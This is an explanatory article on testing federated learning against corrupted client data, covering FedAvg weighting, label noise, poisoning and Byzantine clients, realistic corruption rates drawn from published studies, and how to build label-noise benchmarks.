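# Testing and improving federated learning on corrupted client data

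## Federated learning and what goes wrong with client data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changed copy to a central server, which merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and wanted to learn from people's typed text and photos without collecting either. Google has since used the method in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in its recogniser for "Hey Siri", according to Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. Other groups have proposed it for health records and medical scans.

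Someone who trains a model on a central dataset can check it for wrong labels, bad images and faulty records. In a federation, nobody outside the client can check that client's data. McMahan and colleagues expected some clients to send corrupted updates but left the problem outside the scope of their paper.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent and colleagues divide a typical round into five steps:

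1. The server selects some clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of records, computes the gradient (how the error changes as each of the model's parameters changes), moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.
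4. The server collects the results and combines them.
5. The server updates the shared model, and the next round begins.

The standard formula for combining the results is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w$ denotes the model's parameters, $S_t$ is the set of clients taking part in round $t$, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the copy that client $k$ returns. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ records, and $n$ is the total for all clients in the round. A client with twice as many records therefore gets twice the weight.

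Clients train for many steps between averages. A client with 600 records that makes five passes over them in batches of 10 takes 300 steps before it sends anything, which is enough to start fitting wrong labels. Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a good model if the networks started from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this on pairs of digit-recognition networks. Networks that started from different random parameters averaged into a bad model, while two that started from the same parameters averaged into one with a lower error on the full training set than either original network. In each round of FedAvg, the participating clients all start from the same parameters.

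An invented example with a single parameter shows what a faulty client does to the average. Three hospitals want to estimate $w$, the probability that a chest scan with a certain shadow shows disease. The true figure is 0.9 at all three. Hospital A has 500 such scans, B has 300 and C has 200, but a mistake in C's export script has swapped "diseased" and "healthy" throughout. Each hospital trains until $w$ fits its own labels, so A and B return 0.9 and C returns 0.1. The server computes

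$$0.5\times0.9+0.3\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74.$$

All three hospitals receive 0.74, train again and return the same values as before, so further rounds do not help. If C had held 600 scans, the result would have been 0.56. A real network has far more parameters, and its clients stop training well before they fit their data perfectly, but the weighting works in the same way.

### Cross-device and cross-silo federations

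Cross-device federations link very many small devices, while cross-silo federations link a few institutions. The typical figures below come from Avent and colleagues. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives a somewhat higher number of institutions, usually dozens or hundreds.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Hospitals, banks, data centres | Phones, household devices |
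| Number of clients | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Taking part in one round | Most of them | 50 to 5,000 |
| Taking part again | Round after round | Often never |
| Server can address a given client | Yes | No |
| Dropping out during a round | Few | 5% or more |

The difference between institutions and devices matters for bad data. One faulty hospital among ten equal ones carries a tenth of the weight in every round, but the server can track its updates over time and someone can contact its IT department. One faulty phone among thousands carries little weight, and the server may never receive another update from it. The operator of a phone federation should worry more about a fault that many devices share, such as a bug in one phone model's camera software. Avent and colleagues also expect institutions to clean their data to some extent, but think such cleaning is unlikely on devices.

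### Uneven data

Clients' datasets differ even when every record in them is correct. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Avent and colleagues distinguish several forms. The mix of classes may differ between clients (kangaroos are found in Australia and in zoos), or the same class may look different from place to place (parked cars may be covered in snow). People may label the same input differently because tastes and regional usage vary. Clients may also hold very different amounts of data.

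Most experiments imitate only differences in the mix of classes. The experimenter takes a public dataset and deals it out to simulated clients using the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's class proportions $q$ as

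$$q\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p),$$

where $p$ is the class mix of the whole population and $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. With a very large $\alpha$ every client has the overall mix, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero each client ends up with a single class. They dealt the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, to 100 clients with 500 images each. In the most skewed settings FedAvg reached an accuracy of only 30.1%, against 86.0% for central training, although nobody had altered a single label. Letting the server carry over part of its previous updates (momentum) raised the 30.1% to 76.9%. A low score in a federated experiment is therefore weak evidence of bad data.

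The same value of $\alpha$ can describe different splits. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives each of the $K$ classes the full value $\alpha$, whereas Hsu and colleagues divide it among the classes. With ten equally common classes, 1.0 in Hsu and colleagues' notation therefore equals 0.1 in the 2026 paper's. One measure of how uneven a split is is the chance that two random records from one client share a class. This chance averages $(a+1)/(Ka+1)$, where $a$ is the value per class. For ten classes, it is 0.55 at $a=0.1$, 0.25 at $a=0.5$ and 0.18 at $a=1$, compared with 0.10 when all clients have the same even mix.

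Another common method, used in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023), splits each class's records among the clients in Dirichlet proportions, so clients differ in size as well as in class mix. Researchers also disagree on what counts as severe. *Rethinking LoRA* uses the word for a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, while the experiments in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* go down to 0.001. Comparing two experiments therefore requires knowing both the formula and the parameter value.

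### Label noise, input corruption, data poisoning and Byzantine clients

Four kinds of trouble often go under one name.

Label noise means wrong labels on sound data, as when a phone user dismisses a recommendation by accident or a radiologist outlines a tumour too widely. Input corruption means damaged data with correct labels, as when a phone with a poor camera upscales its pictures. In data poisoning, somebody deliberately alters a client's data, and the client still trains on that data as instructed. A Byzantine client may send the server any update, whatever its data. The term comes from a distributed computing problem in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors, but a software fault can also make a client Byzantine.

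The usual order, from least to most able to change a client's update, is input corruption, label noise, data poisoning and Byzantine clients. Part of this order follows logically, because a poisoner can reproduce any accidental change to the data, and a Byzantine client can send anything that a poisoned client would send.

The three-hospital example shows how far each kind of corruption can move the average. Suppose that hospital C's scanner is so noisy that the shadow carries no information about the patient. C's value then drifts to the overall rate of disease among its patients, say 0.5, and the average is 0.82. Swapped labels gave 0.74. A poisoner who marks every scan healthy brings C's value to 0 and the average to 0.72, the lowest that any choice of labels can produce. A Byzantine hospital can send a value that is not a probability, such as −3.6, which brings the average to zero, or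 −1,000, which brings it far lower. It can also overstate how many scans it has.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved that such a limit on wrong labels exists for softmax regression, a simple classifier that turns weighted sums of the inputs into class probabilities. For one record and one class, the gradient is the input multiplied by the gap between the predicted probability and the label, which is either 0 or 1. That gap lies between −1 and 1 whether the label is right or wrong. If the inputs are non-negative, as pixel values are, the gradient for one class can therefore be no longer than the client's average input $\bar a$, and the gradient for all $K$ classes no longer than $\sqrt{K}\,\lVert\bar a\rVert$. The gradient of a mislabelled client and the average gradient of the honest ones can then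 differ by at most

$$2\sqrt{K}\,\max_k\lVert\bar a_k\rVert,$$

where the maximum runs over all clients, even if every label is wrong. In their experiments with small neural networks the disturbance stayed bounded too. Because the limit grows with the inputs, a poisoner who can change the inputs as well as the labels has more room. A Byzantine client has no limit.

Input corruption is ranked as less harmful than label noise on the basis of an experiment. In *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, Scott, Luo and Ho (2026) trained a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 across ten clients, and it reached 69.7% accuracy with clean data. When eight of the ten clients had random wrong labels on 60% of their images, accuracy fell to 31.1%. When the same share of images had random pixel noise instead, accuracy was 70.8%, slightly higher than with clean data, probably because mild noise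 works like the random variation that engineers often add to training images. The experiment covered only one type of noise at one strength, and the ranking can change with the kind of damage. For example, a bug that inverts every pixel could well do as much harm as swapped labels.

At the upper end, too, the distance is smaller than it looks once the poisoner has a free choice of data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, considered a federation in which $f$ of $n$ clients have wholly poisoned data and every client has $b$ bad records among its $m$. For a broad class of training problems, they proved that the smallest error any method can guarantee is of the order

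$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2+\frac{b}{m}\,\sigma^2\right).$$

Here $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ from one another, $\sigma^2$ measures how much gradients vary from record to record within a client, and $\mu$ is a constant that depends on the shape of the error function. A method designed for Byzantine clients already achieves the first term. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) showed that in personalised federated learning, where each client has its own model, poisoned data can have the same effect as any malicious gradient, given certain guarantees about how well the system learns.

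The formula is also useful beyond attacks. When clients differ a lot, $\zeta^2$ is large, and a given number of bad records can do more harm if they make up all the data of a few clients than if they are spread across all clients. This describes the worst case, and random mistakes will do less damage, but it gives experimenters a reason to report which clients hold the bad records as well as how many there are.

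### Why bad data are harder to handle in a federation

Ordinary debugging is the first thing to fail in federated learning, because the server has no data to run the usual analysis tools on. Avent and colleagues give the example of a preprocessing bug that inverts pixels or runs words together, which those tools would often find in a data centre. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) describes the same difficulty with hospitals' outlines of organs and tumours, where annotators miss objects, add spurious ones or confuse one class with another.

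Sometimes the server cannot examine a client's update either, because a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation shows it only the combined update. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on a random mask that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks hide the individual updates but cancel in the sum. Secure aggregation is hard to combine with robust aggregation rules, which limit the influence of outlying updates, because most of these rules need to see each update separately.

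Averaging also carries one client's errors to all the others. Hospitals A and B had faultless labels and still received 0.74. In the experiments of Scott and colleagues, two clients with 60% wrong labels lowered the shared model's accuracy from 69.7% to 64.6%, and six lowered it to 43.4%. The wrong labels also become harder to find as the shared model learns them. Scott and colleagues ranked the images within each faulty client by how poorly the model's prediction matched the label. A mislabelled image ranked as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one 93% of the time in the mildest setting, but only 70% in the heaviest. Guessing would give 50%.

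The hardest problem is that an honest client with rare data looks like a faulty one. Suppose hospital C's labels were correct, because the shadow in its patients is usually a harmless old scar. C still sends 0.1 and the average is still 0.74, but 0.74 is now the correct figure for all 1,000 scans. A server that discarded C as an outlier would return to 0.9, which is far too high for C's patients.

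The theory is little help in telling the two cases apart. Peng and colleagues derived a limit of the same form, $2\sqrt{K}$ times the largest average input, for how far an honest client can stray from the average. When they gave each client a single class, the measured deviation of honest clients came close to that of the poisoned one. *ProDiGy* (2025), a paper on defences against Byzantine clients, also warns that very uneven data can resemble an attack. Scott and colleagues tested for the effect directly by scoring clients for suspicion in runs where all the data were clean, then comparing the clients that were corrupted in other runs with the rest. A fair score would rank a client from the first group above one from the second 50% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 this rate ranged from 36% to 67%, depending on the score and the split.

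Researchers disagree about how well the model's error on a client's own labels can still reveal wrong labels. *FedRG* (2026), which proposes a detection method, argues that the error alone becomes unreliable when clients differ. Scott and colleagues found that it worked well for whole clients. When they ranked clients by the shared model's accuracy on each client's own labels, a mislabelled client ranked as more suspect than a clean one 91% of the time, even in the most uneven CIFAR-10 split. But those clients differed mainly in their mix of classes, and each class looked the same at every client. If hospital C's labels were correct but its patients really did break the pattern, it would score as badly as a hospital with swapped labels.

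## Deciding which corruption to test for

A test on corrupted data has three main settings: the type of corruption, the share of clients that have it, and how badly it affects each of those clients. These settings can change which method performs best. Scott and colleagues compared two signs of bad data that a server might look for: a mismatch between the model's prediction and the recorded label, and the model's uncertainty. The mismatch was the better sign of wrong labels, but uncertainty gained an advantage on noisy images as the noise affected more of the federation. Someone who tested only wrong labels could therefore pick the weaker detector for a federation with faulty cameras.

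The share of clients and the damage within them combine into the share of bad records in the whole federation. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ records and a fraction $p_k$ of them is bad, this share is

$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\sum_k n_k\,p_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

The overall share of bad records is 10% when a tenth of equally large clients have only bad records, and also when every client has 10% bad records. A broken export script could cause the first pattern and ordinary human error the second, so it helps to start from the causes when deciding which pattern to test.

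### Where bad data come from

The best evidence concerns labels on medical images, because researchers can compare outlines that several people, or a person and a program, drew on the same scan.

Automatic labelling is one source of trouble. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology*, trained a model to outline three kinds of lung damage on CT scans at six German university hospitals. At three hospitals people drew the training outlines by hand, and at the other three people corrected outlines drawn by software. The corrected outlines had more separate pieces, and models did worse on them. The best model for the hand-drawn group reached an average Dice score (the overlap between two outlines, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match) of 0.47, against 0.41 for the other group. Bujotzek and colleagues blame vague labelling instructions. However,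 each group supplied its own test scans and labels, so the gap may also reflect harder cases or errors in the labels used for scoring.

Human annotators also disagree with one another. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* collects six datasets that show this disagreement. In five of them, several raters outlined the same images, and the sixth includes both an expert's outlines and a program's. Boundary positions varied in all six datasets, and five had missing or additional objects. Annotators confused classes in only one dataset, but four of the six had a single class, which made this error impossible. Simulating bad outlines by swapping classes at random would therefore miss the most common errors.

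Labelling skill may differ between hospitals too. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) gives the example of one hospital where a first-year resident labels the images and another where several experienced people agree on each label. This is a plausible illustration, but it includes no error rate. In some tasks, even experts cannot agree on which labels are good. *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation*, a study of brain scans taken soon after tumour surgery, found low agreement between raters of annotation quality. Models scored worse on cases with poorer annotations, but part of that drop may come from the unreliable reference outlines.

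A federation can measure how much its annotators disagree by having them all label scans from the same public dataset. Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) did this with heart images at eight German hospitals in *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*. The method takes little effort and reveals nothing about the hospitals' own patients, and experimenters can then reproduce the measured level of disagreement.

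Evidence on sensors is weaker. In the six-hospital lung federation, the scanners came from four manufacturers and voxels (three-dimensional pixels) ranged in volume from 0.15 to 4.84 cubic millimetres. This is a large difference between clients, but a coarse scan is not necessarily faulty. Experiments on damaged images usually add the damage artificially. *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025) degraded one client's dental X-rays. The federated model still beat both a centrally trained model and models trained at single sites on every measure except the largest distance between two outlines. Excluding the faulty client did not change the ranking. *FedAgain* (2026), on recognising kidney stones in endoscope images, corrupts 30% of clients by default and calls this realistic, but the figure is an assumption. Neither experiment can show how often hospitals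 have bad images.

Published reports describe faults in storage and transmission but give no rates. Bujotzek and colleagues met corrupted files, files that broke the agreed format, and outlines that did not reference the right scan. Missing values are easier to count. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* used routine records from five intensive-care databases to predict when patients could breathe without a ventilator. Between 40% and 100% of laboratory values were missing, depending on the site and the variable, because hospitals order different tests and record them differently. Dropping episodes with less than 30% of their data removed 86.7% of the episodes in one database and 9.7% in another. A test for health records should therefore include missing values and vary their frequency between clients.

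Concern about free-riding, in which a participant contributes poor data to obtain the shared model or a payment, is based only on argument. *Federated Learning* (2021), a paper on medical applications, argues that if all clients receive the same reward, or none, some will profit from low-quality data while others bear the cost of good data. This is a sensible reason to include a careless client in a test, but it doesn't show how many to include.

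### How running federations found their bad data

Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed account in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*. They trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites. The organisers gave every site written labelling instructions with pictures of common mistakes, software for preparing the scans, and interactive training sessions, but the data still contained some wrong outlines.

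The organisers could notice and correct faults during training if they clearly lowered the shared model's overall validation score. They found subtler faults only after training had ended, by looking for sites where the shared model scored unusually low on local validation scans. One of these, Site 48, had 46 cases and shared a small sample of its data, which contained wrong outlines.

Site 48 was one of 49 institutions in the federated training and held about 0.8% of the cases. The shared model kept improving, which Pati and colleagues attribute to the site's small size. They do not know how much better the model would have been without the faulty data. At least one site in 49 had faulty data, and there may have been more, because the search could find only faults that lowered a site's score.

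Bujotzek and colleagues had a similar experience. Before training, they ran programs that checked each scan's dimensions and orientation, the number of labels, and the link between scan and outline. Some inconsistent labels passed these checks, and the researchers noticed them only because the model did badly at particular hospitals. Someone then had to inspect the data by hand on site.

Tölle and colleagues looked for errors by comparing the relative positions of anatomical landmarks across their eight hospitals. This reveals outliers without disclosing patient information. For example, if a hospital had swapped the names of two landmarks, its points would form a different pattern from those of the other hospitals.

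These accounts suggest that a hospital test should use outlines that look plausible but are wrong, all at one site. A scan with the wrong number of dimensions is a poor choice, because a simple program would reject it before training. Such checks are less likely on phones, so the cruder faults are worth testing there too.

### How many clients to corrupt

Research on deliberate attacks used to assume that a very large share of clients were malicious. Typical experiments had 50 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round, and an attacker controlled between 20% and 50% of them. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues changed this in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) by examining what these percentages would mean in practice. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones.

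Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25, so the whole set would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker could instead rent or build a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), but would have to evade malware scanners and keep up with frequent changes to the training software. An attacker with that much access would make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud than by corrupting the model. An app insider might reach more than 10% of clients, but could probably also take over the server, which would make any defence there useless.

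They proposed the following ranges for experiments:

| | Practical range | Earlier attack experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 1,000 to 10 billion devices, or 2 to 100 institutions | 50 to 100 |
| Taking part in one round | A small fraction of devices, or all institutions | All |
| Clients with poisoned data | At most 0.1% | 20% to 50% |
| Byzantine clients | At most 0.01%, devices only | 20% to 50% |
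| Records on an average device | 50 to 1,000 | Not studied for devices |
| Records on a poisoned client | Up to 100 times the average | About the average |

The practical figures come from surveys and discussions among specialists. Nobody counted compromised phones to obtain them.

Shejwalkar and colleagues flipped the labels on 0.1% of clients and combined the updates by plain averaging. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 85.4% to 85.3% on a set of shopping records. The FEMNIST figures are inconsistent with the paper's results section, which gives a drop of about five points. Even a five-point drop is much milder than the complete failure that earlier authors had argued a single bad client could cause under plain averaging.

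The losses are small because the server picks few clients in each round. In the FEMNIST experiment, 34 of the 34,000 clients were poisoned, and the server picked 50 clients per round. Only about one round in 20 included a poisoned client, and the clean rounds in between could repair the damage. The attack was also much stronger than an accident would be. Each poisoned client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 flipped labels, while the average client held only 20 to 50 records.

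The 0.1% limit suits services that check their devices. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes attackers who hijack real devices from those who create fake ones. Because hijacking is expensive, experiments on it assume that less than 1% of clients are malicious, which fits Gboard or Apple's Siri. Experiments on fake clients, which are cheap to create, assume more than 10%, which fits an app built on insecure third-party software or a social network with many fake accounts.

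Accidents need a separate estimate, because the cost of an attack doesn't limit how common they are. If 4% of users own a phone model with a camera bug, the test should corrupt 4% of clients, which is forty times the limit for poisoned data. Mistakes by users are probably even more widespread, so a realistic test would put a few wrong labels on every phone.

### How much to damage within each client

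Most experiments on poisoned data flip every label on the clients they choose. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) considered this unrealistic for the two tasks they studied, recognising spam text messages and malicious Android apps. A spammer can send messages that a phone's owner mistakes for legitimate ones, but cannot stop everyone else's messages from arriving. The researchers therefore varied both the share of bad clients and the share of labels flipped on each.

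The simulated phone federation used FedAvg with 200 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. With all labels flipped on 5% of clients, accuracy fell by no more than 0.14 percentage points. With 40% of clients affected but only a quarter of the labels flipped on each, it fell by 0.81 points for spam and 1.21 for malware. When the same 40% had all their labels flipped, the spam filter's accuracy fell from 98.58% to zero. Training had probably collapsed completely, since guessing between two classes should get about half the answers right.

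Their results also allow a comparison between concentrated and scattered errors. The overall shares below are approximate, because the clients differed in size.

| Labels flipped overall | Clients affected | Labels flipped on each | Accuracy lost, spam (points) | Accuracy lost, malware (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 40% | 25% | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 9.68 | 2.00 |
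| 20% | 40% | 50% | 4.02 | 1.26 |
| 30% | 30% | 100% | 41.83 | 3.25 |
| 30% | 40% | 75% | 45.79 | 1.54 |

For the spam filter, the overall share of errors mattered far more than how they were distributed. Concentrated errors did more harm in some rows and less in others, and the results varied a lot between runs (the 9.68 has a standard deviation of 14.53). Farhadkhani and colleagues showed theoretically that concentrated errors can be worse. These runs don't contradict that, because the theoretical result depends on how much honest clients differ, and here the clients differed mainly in size.

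The malware detector lost far less accuracy than the spam filter when 20% and 30% of the data was corrupted, so a level of corruption that is safe for one task may be very harmful for another. An experimenter should raise the overall share of corrupted data in steps until accuracy collapses, then consider whether a real fault could corrupt that much data.

Bi and colleagues call 5% of clients a practical limit for poisoned data and present this as consistent with Shejwalkar and colleagues, whose limit is fifty times lower. Settings that a paper describes as realistic are therefore worth checking against their original source.

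### Uneven data

Both sets of reassuring results might depend on how similar the clients are. Bi and colleagues checked this for poisoned data by varying the class mix between clients, with Dirichlet parameters from 0.5 to 10. They saw no effect at any setting when 5% of clients had half or all of their labels flipped.

Byzantine clients may be different. A 2025 workshop paper, *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, adapted existing attacks to uneven data and found that it gives an attacker more room to manipulate updates. This makes sense because a false update is easier to hide among honest updates that already differ widely. Experiments by Bi and colleagues suggest the opposite. In one of their standard attacks, 5% of Byzantine clients lowered the spam filter's score by 2.13 points in the most uneven split and 4.33 in the most even one. However, they had not adapted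 the attack to uneven data, so it may not have exploited the extra room.

An uneven split can also hide accidental faults, so an experimenter should run every level of corruption on at least one fairly even split and one very uneven one. Each split needs a run with clean data for comparison.

### One bad site in a small network

A network of four hospitals can't have 0.1% of its clients corrupted, because a single corrupted hospital is 25% of them. That hospital also takes part in every round, so there are no clean rounds to repair the damage.

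Shejwalkar and colleagues did test institutions, and found that poisoned data had no effect even under plain averaging. But they simulated 50 institutions whose bad data came from a small percentage of their customers or patients. A broken export script at one of four hospitals is a much larger fault. Bi and colleagues came closer by simulating 20 organisations that all took part in every round. The spam filter lost 0.06 points when one organisation had flipped labels, 0.91 with two, 6.59 with four and 20.04 with six. One hospital in four corresponds to five of those 20 organisations, which is in the range where plain averaging was failing on spam. The malware detector lost only 0.34 points with four bad organisations and 1.65 with six.

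The percentage of corrupted clients can still be misleading, because FedAvg weights clients by size. In one dataset from *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, four medical centres hold 980, 291, 171 and 64 scans, so one faulty centre could account for between 4% and 65% of the data, depending on which it is. When the benchmark makes roughly half of the clients noisy, the share of noisy images ranges from 29% to 74% across its six datasets. In another setting, every client has 50% noisy images, and the overall share stays close to 50%. An image counts as noisy here if its label came from one randomly chosen rater (or from the program) instead of the reference, so many noisy labels may be nearly right.

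A small network should run the test once for each site, with a different faulty site each time, and report the worst result as well as the average. Some federations, including the one run by Bujotzek and colleagues, give every site equal weight, which makes a small faulty site more harmful and a large one less so.

The number of sites to corrupt at once depends on whether their faults are independent. If each hospital independently has a 5% chance of a serious labelling fault, the chance of at least one fault among four hospitals is 19% and the chance of two or more is only 1.4%, so corrupting one site is the natural choice. Among 49 hospitals, the chance of at least one fault is 92%. But hospitals that use the same labelling software can all develop faults at the same time. In the lung federation, three of the six sites had started from automatic outlines, and a test for such a network should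 corrupt half of the sites in the same way.

### Plausible settings

The settings below are starting points. An operator who has local measurements should use those instead. "Measured" means somebody observed the figure in real data. "Assumed" means the figure comes from expert judgement, experimental convention or an estimate based on the causes of the fault.

| Federation | Corruption | Clients affected | Damage within each client |
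|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | Users' labelling mistakes | All (assumed) | 5% to 10% of labels (assumed) |
| Phones | Fault in one phone model | That model's share of all clients (the operator can measure it) | All records from the affected sensor, from mild to severe (assumed) |
| Phones with device checks | Poisoned data | Up to 0.1% (assumed by Shejwalkar and colleagues) | 25% to 100% of labels (assumed) |
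| Apps open to fake accounts | Byzantine clients | More than 10% (assumed, following Mozaffari and colleagues) | Any update (assumed) |
| Institutions | Wrong labels at one site | One site; at least 1 in 49 (measured by Pati and colleagues) | 25%, 50% and 100% of labels (assumed) |
| Institutions | Labels drafted by software | Half of the sites; 3 of 6 (measured by Bujotzek and colleagues) | Real software outlines, where a dataset includes them (measured) |
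| Institutions | Disagreement between annotators | All (assumed) | Real outlines from individual raters (measured) |
| Institutions | Missing laboratory values | All (assumed) | 40% to 100% of values, varying by site and variable (measured in five intensive-care databases) |
| Institutions | Poor images | One site (assumed) | All images, from mild to severe (assumed) |
| Institutions | Careless or free-riding participant | One site (assumed) | 50% to 100% of labels (assumed) |

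## Building a test with wrong labels

To test a method on wrong labels, an experimenter usually takes a public dataset with reliable labels and makes some of them wrong on purpose. The construction has four steps:

1. Split the training data among simulated clients.
2. Assign each client a noise rate.
3. Choose which wrong class each flipped label moves to.
4. Keep a separate test set with correct labels, so that a model scores well only if it has learned the true classes.

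Storing the original training labels is also useful because the experimenter can later check whether a method for detecting wrong labels flagged the ones that were changed. The methods being tested must not have access to the original labels.

Some tests add the noise before splitting the data among clients. *FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for label noise in federated learning, uses both orders. One version corrupts the whole dataset at a single rate and then splits it. The other splits the data first and then corrupts each client's labels separately. Only the second order lets the experimenter set each client's noise rate, and the later benchmarks below use that order.

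For small clients, the method of choosing which labels to flip also matters. If a program flips each label with a probability of 40%, a client with 100 records can easily have anywhere from 30% to 50% of its labels wrong. Flipping the labels of exactly 40% of each client's records, chosen at random, avoids this.

### Transition matrices

A transition matrix $T$ describes how labels flip. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that a record of true class $i$ carries the label $j$, so each row sums to one and the diagonal gives the probability that a record of each class keeps its correct label.

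Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over all other classes. With a noise rate $\varepsilon$ and $C$ classes,

$$T_{ii}=1-\varepsilon,\qquad T_{ij}=\frac{\varepsilon}{C-1}\quad\text{for } j\neq i.$$

Pair-flip noise, also called asymmetric noise, sends all the errors of a class to one other class. The diagonal is again $1-\varepsilon$, one other entry in each row is $\varepsilon$, and the rest are zero. With four classes and 30% noise, the two matrices are

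$$T_{\text{sym}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.7&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.7&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_{\text{pair}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3&0&0\\0&0.7&0.3&0\\0&0&0.7&0.3\\0.3&0&0&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference between pair flips and symmetric flips grows with the number of classes. Each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images. At 40% noise, 3,000 cat images keep the label "cat" under either scheme. Under pair flips, the other 2,000 might all be labeled "dog", so the most common wrong label covers 40% of the class. Under symmetric flips, they are spread over the other nine classes, about 222 to each, so the most common wrong label covers about 4.4%.

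The correct label remains the most common one for each class as long as the noise rate is below 50% for pair flips, or below 90% for symmetric flips with ten classes. A noise rate therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports the type of noise.

When noise types are mixed across clients, no single noise matrix describes every client. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies symmetric noise to half of the clients and pair flips to the other half. If all clients are equally large and have 40% noise, 22% of a class's examples across the federation get the most common wrong label, compared with 40% at a client with pair flips and 4.4% at a client with symmetric noise.

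Pair-flip results can be hard to compare because the classes can be paired in different ways. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes two common versions: each class flips to the next one on the list, or the classes form fixed pairs that swap labels. CIFAR-10 lists its classes alphabetically, so the first version relabels ships as trucks and trucks as airplanes. Pair flips therefore don't necessarily imitate mistakes that a person would make.

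The other detail is whether a symmetric flip can pick the true class. Liang and colleagues exclude this. Jiang and colleagues write that a label flips "into all possible classes", which could include the true one. With ten classes, a nominal flip rate of 40% would then leave only 36% of the labels wrong. Counting the wrong labels after the corruption gives the actual rate.

### FedNoisy: noise on uneven data

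Liang and colleagues combined four ways of splitting the data with five noise conditions, for 20 settings in total. One split was even, one varied only the clients' sizes, one gave clients uneven class mixes (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), and one gave each client just three classes. One noise condition left the labels clean. Two applied symmetric noise or pair flips at 40% for every client, and the other two applied the same noise types at a separate rate for each client, drawn at random between 30% and 50%. They kept this range narrow because a wider one can move the overall share of wrong labels away from 40% when clients differ in size.

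The table gives the accuracy of plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, in per cent, for four of the five noise conditions.

| Split | Clean | Symmetric, common rate | Pair flips, common rate | Symmetric, separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 90.8 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 65.5 |
| Uneven sizes | 91.3 | 64.3 | 57.1 | 62.9 |
| Uneven class mixes | 78.7 | 30.4 | 42.0 | 26.1 |
| Three classes per client | 73.1 | 33.0 | 44.1 | 17.3 |

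Pair flips did more damage than symmetric noise on the even split, as they usually do in central training at high noise rates. When the clients' class mixes differed, symmetric noise did more damage. Liang and colleagues suspect class imbalance but did not isolate the cause. A test that uses only pair flips may therefore miss the more damaging type of noise.

In further runs at noise rates from 10% upwards, accuracy on uneven class mixes fell fastest at low rates and then levelled off, whereas on the even split it fell faster as the noise increased. A test on uneven data should therefore include rates such as 10% and 20%, since much of the accuracy loss has already occurred by 40%.

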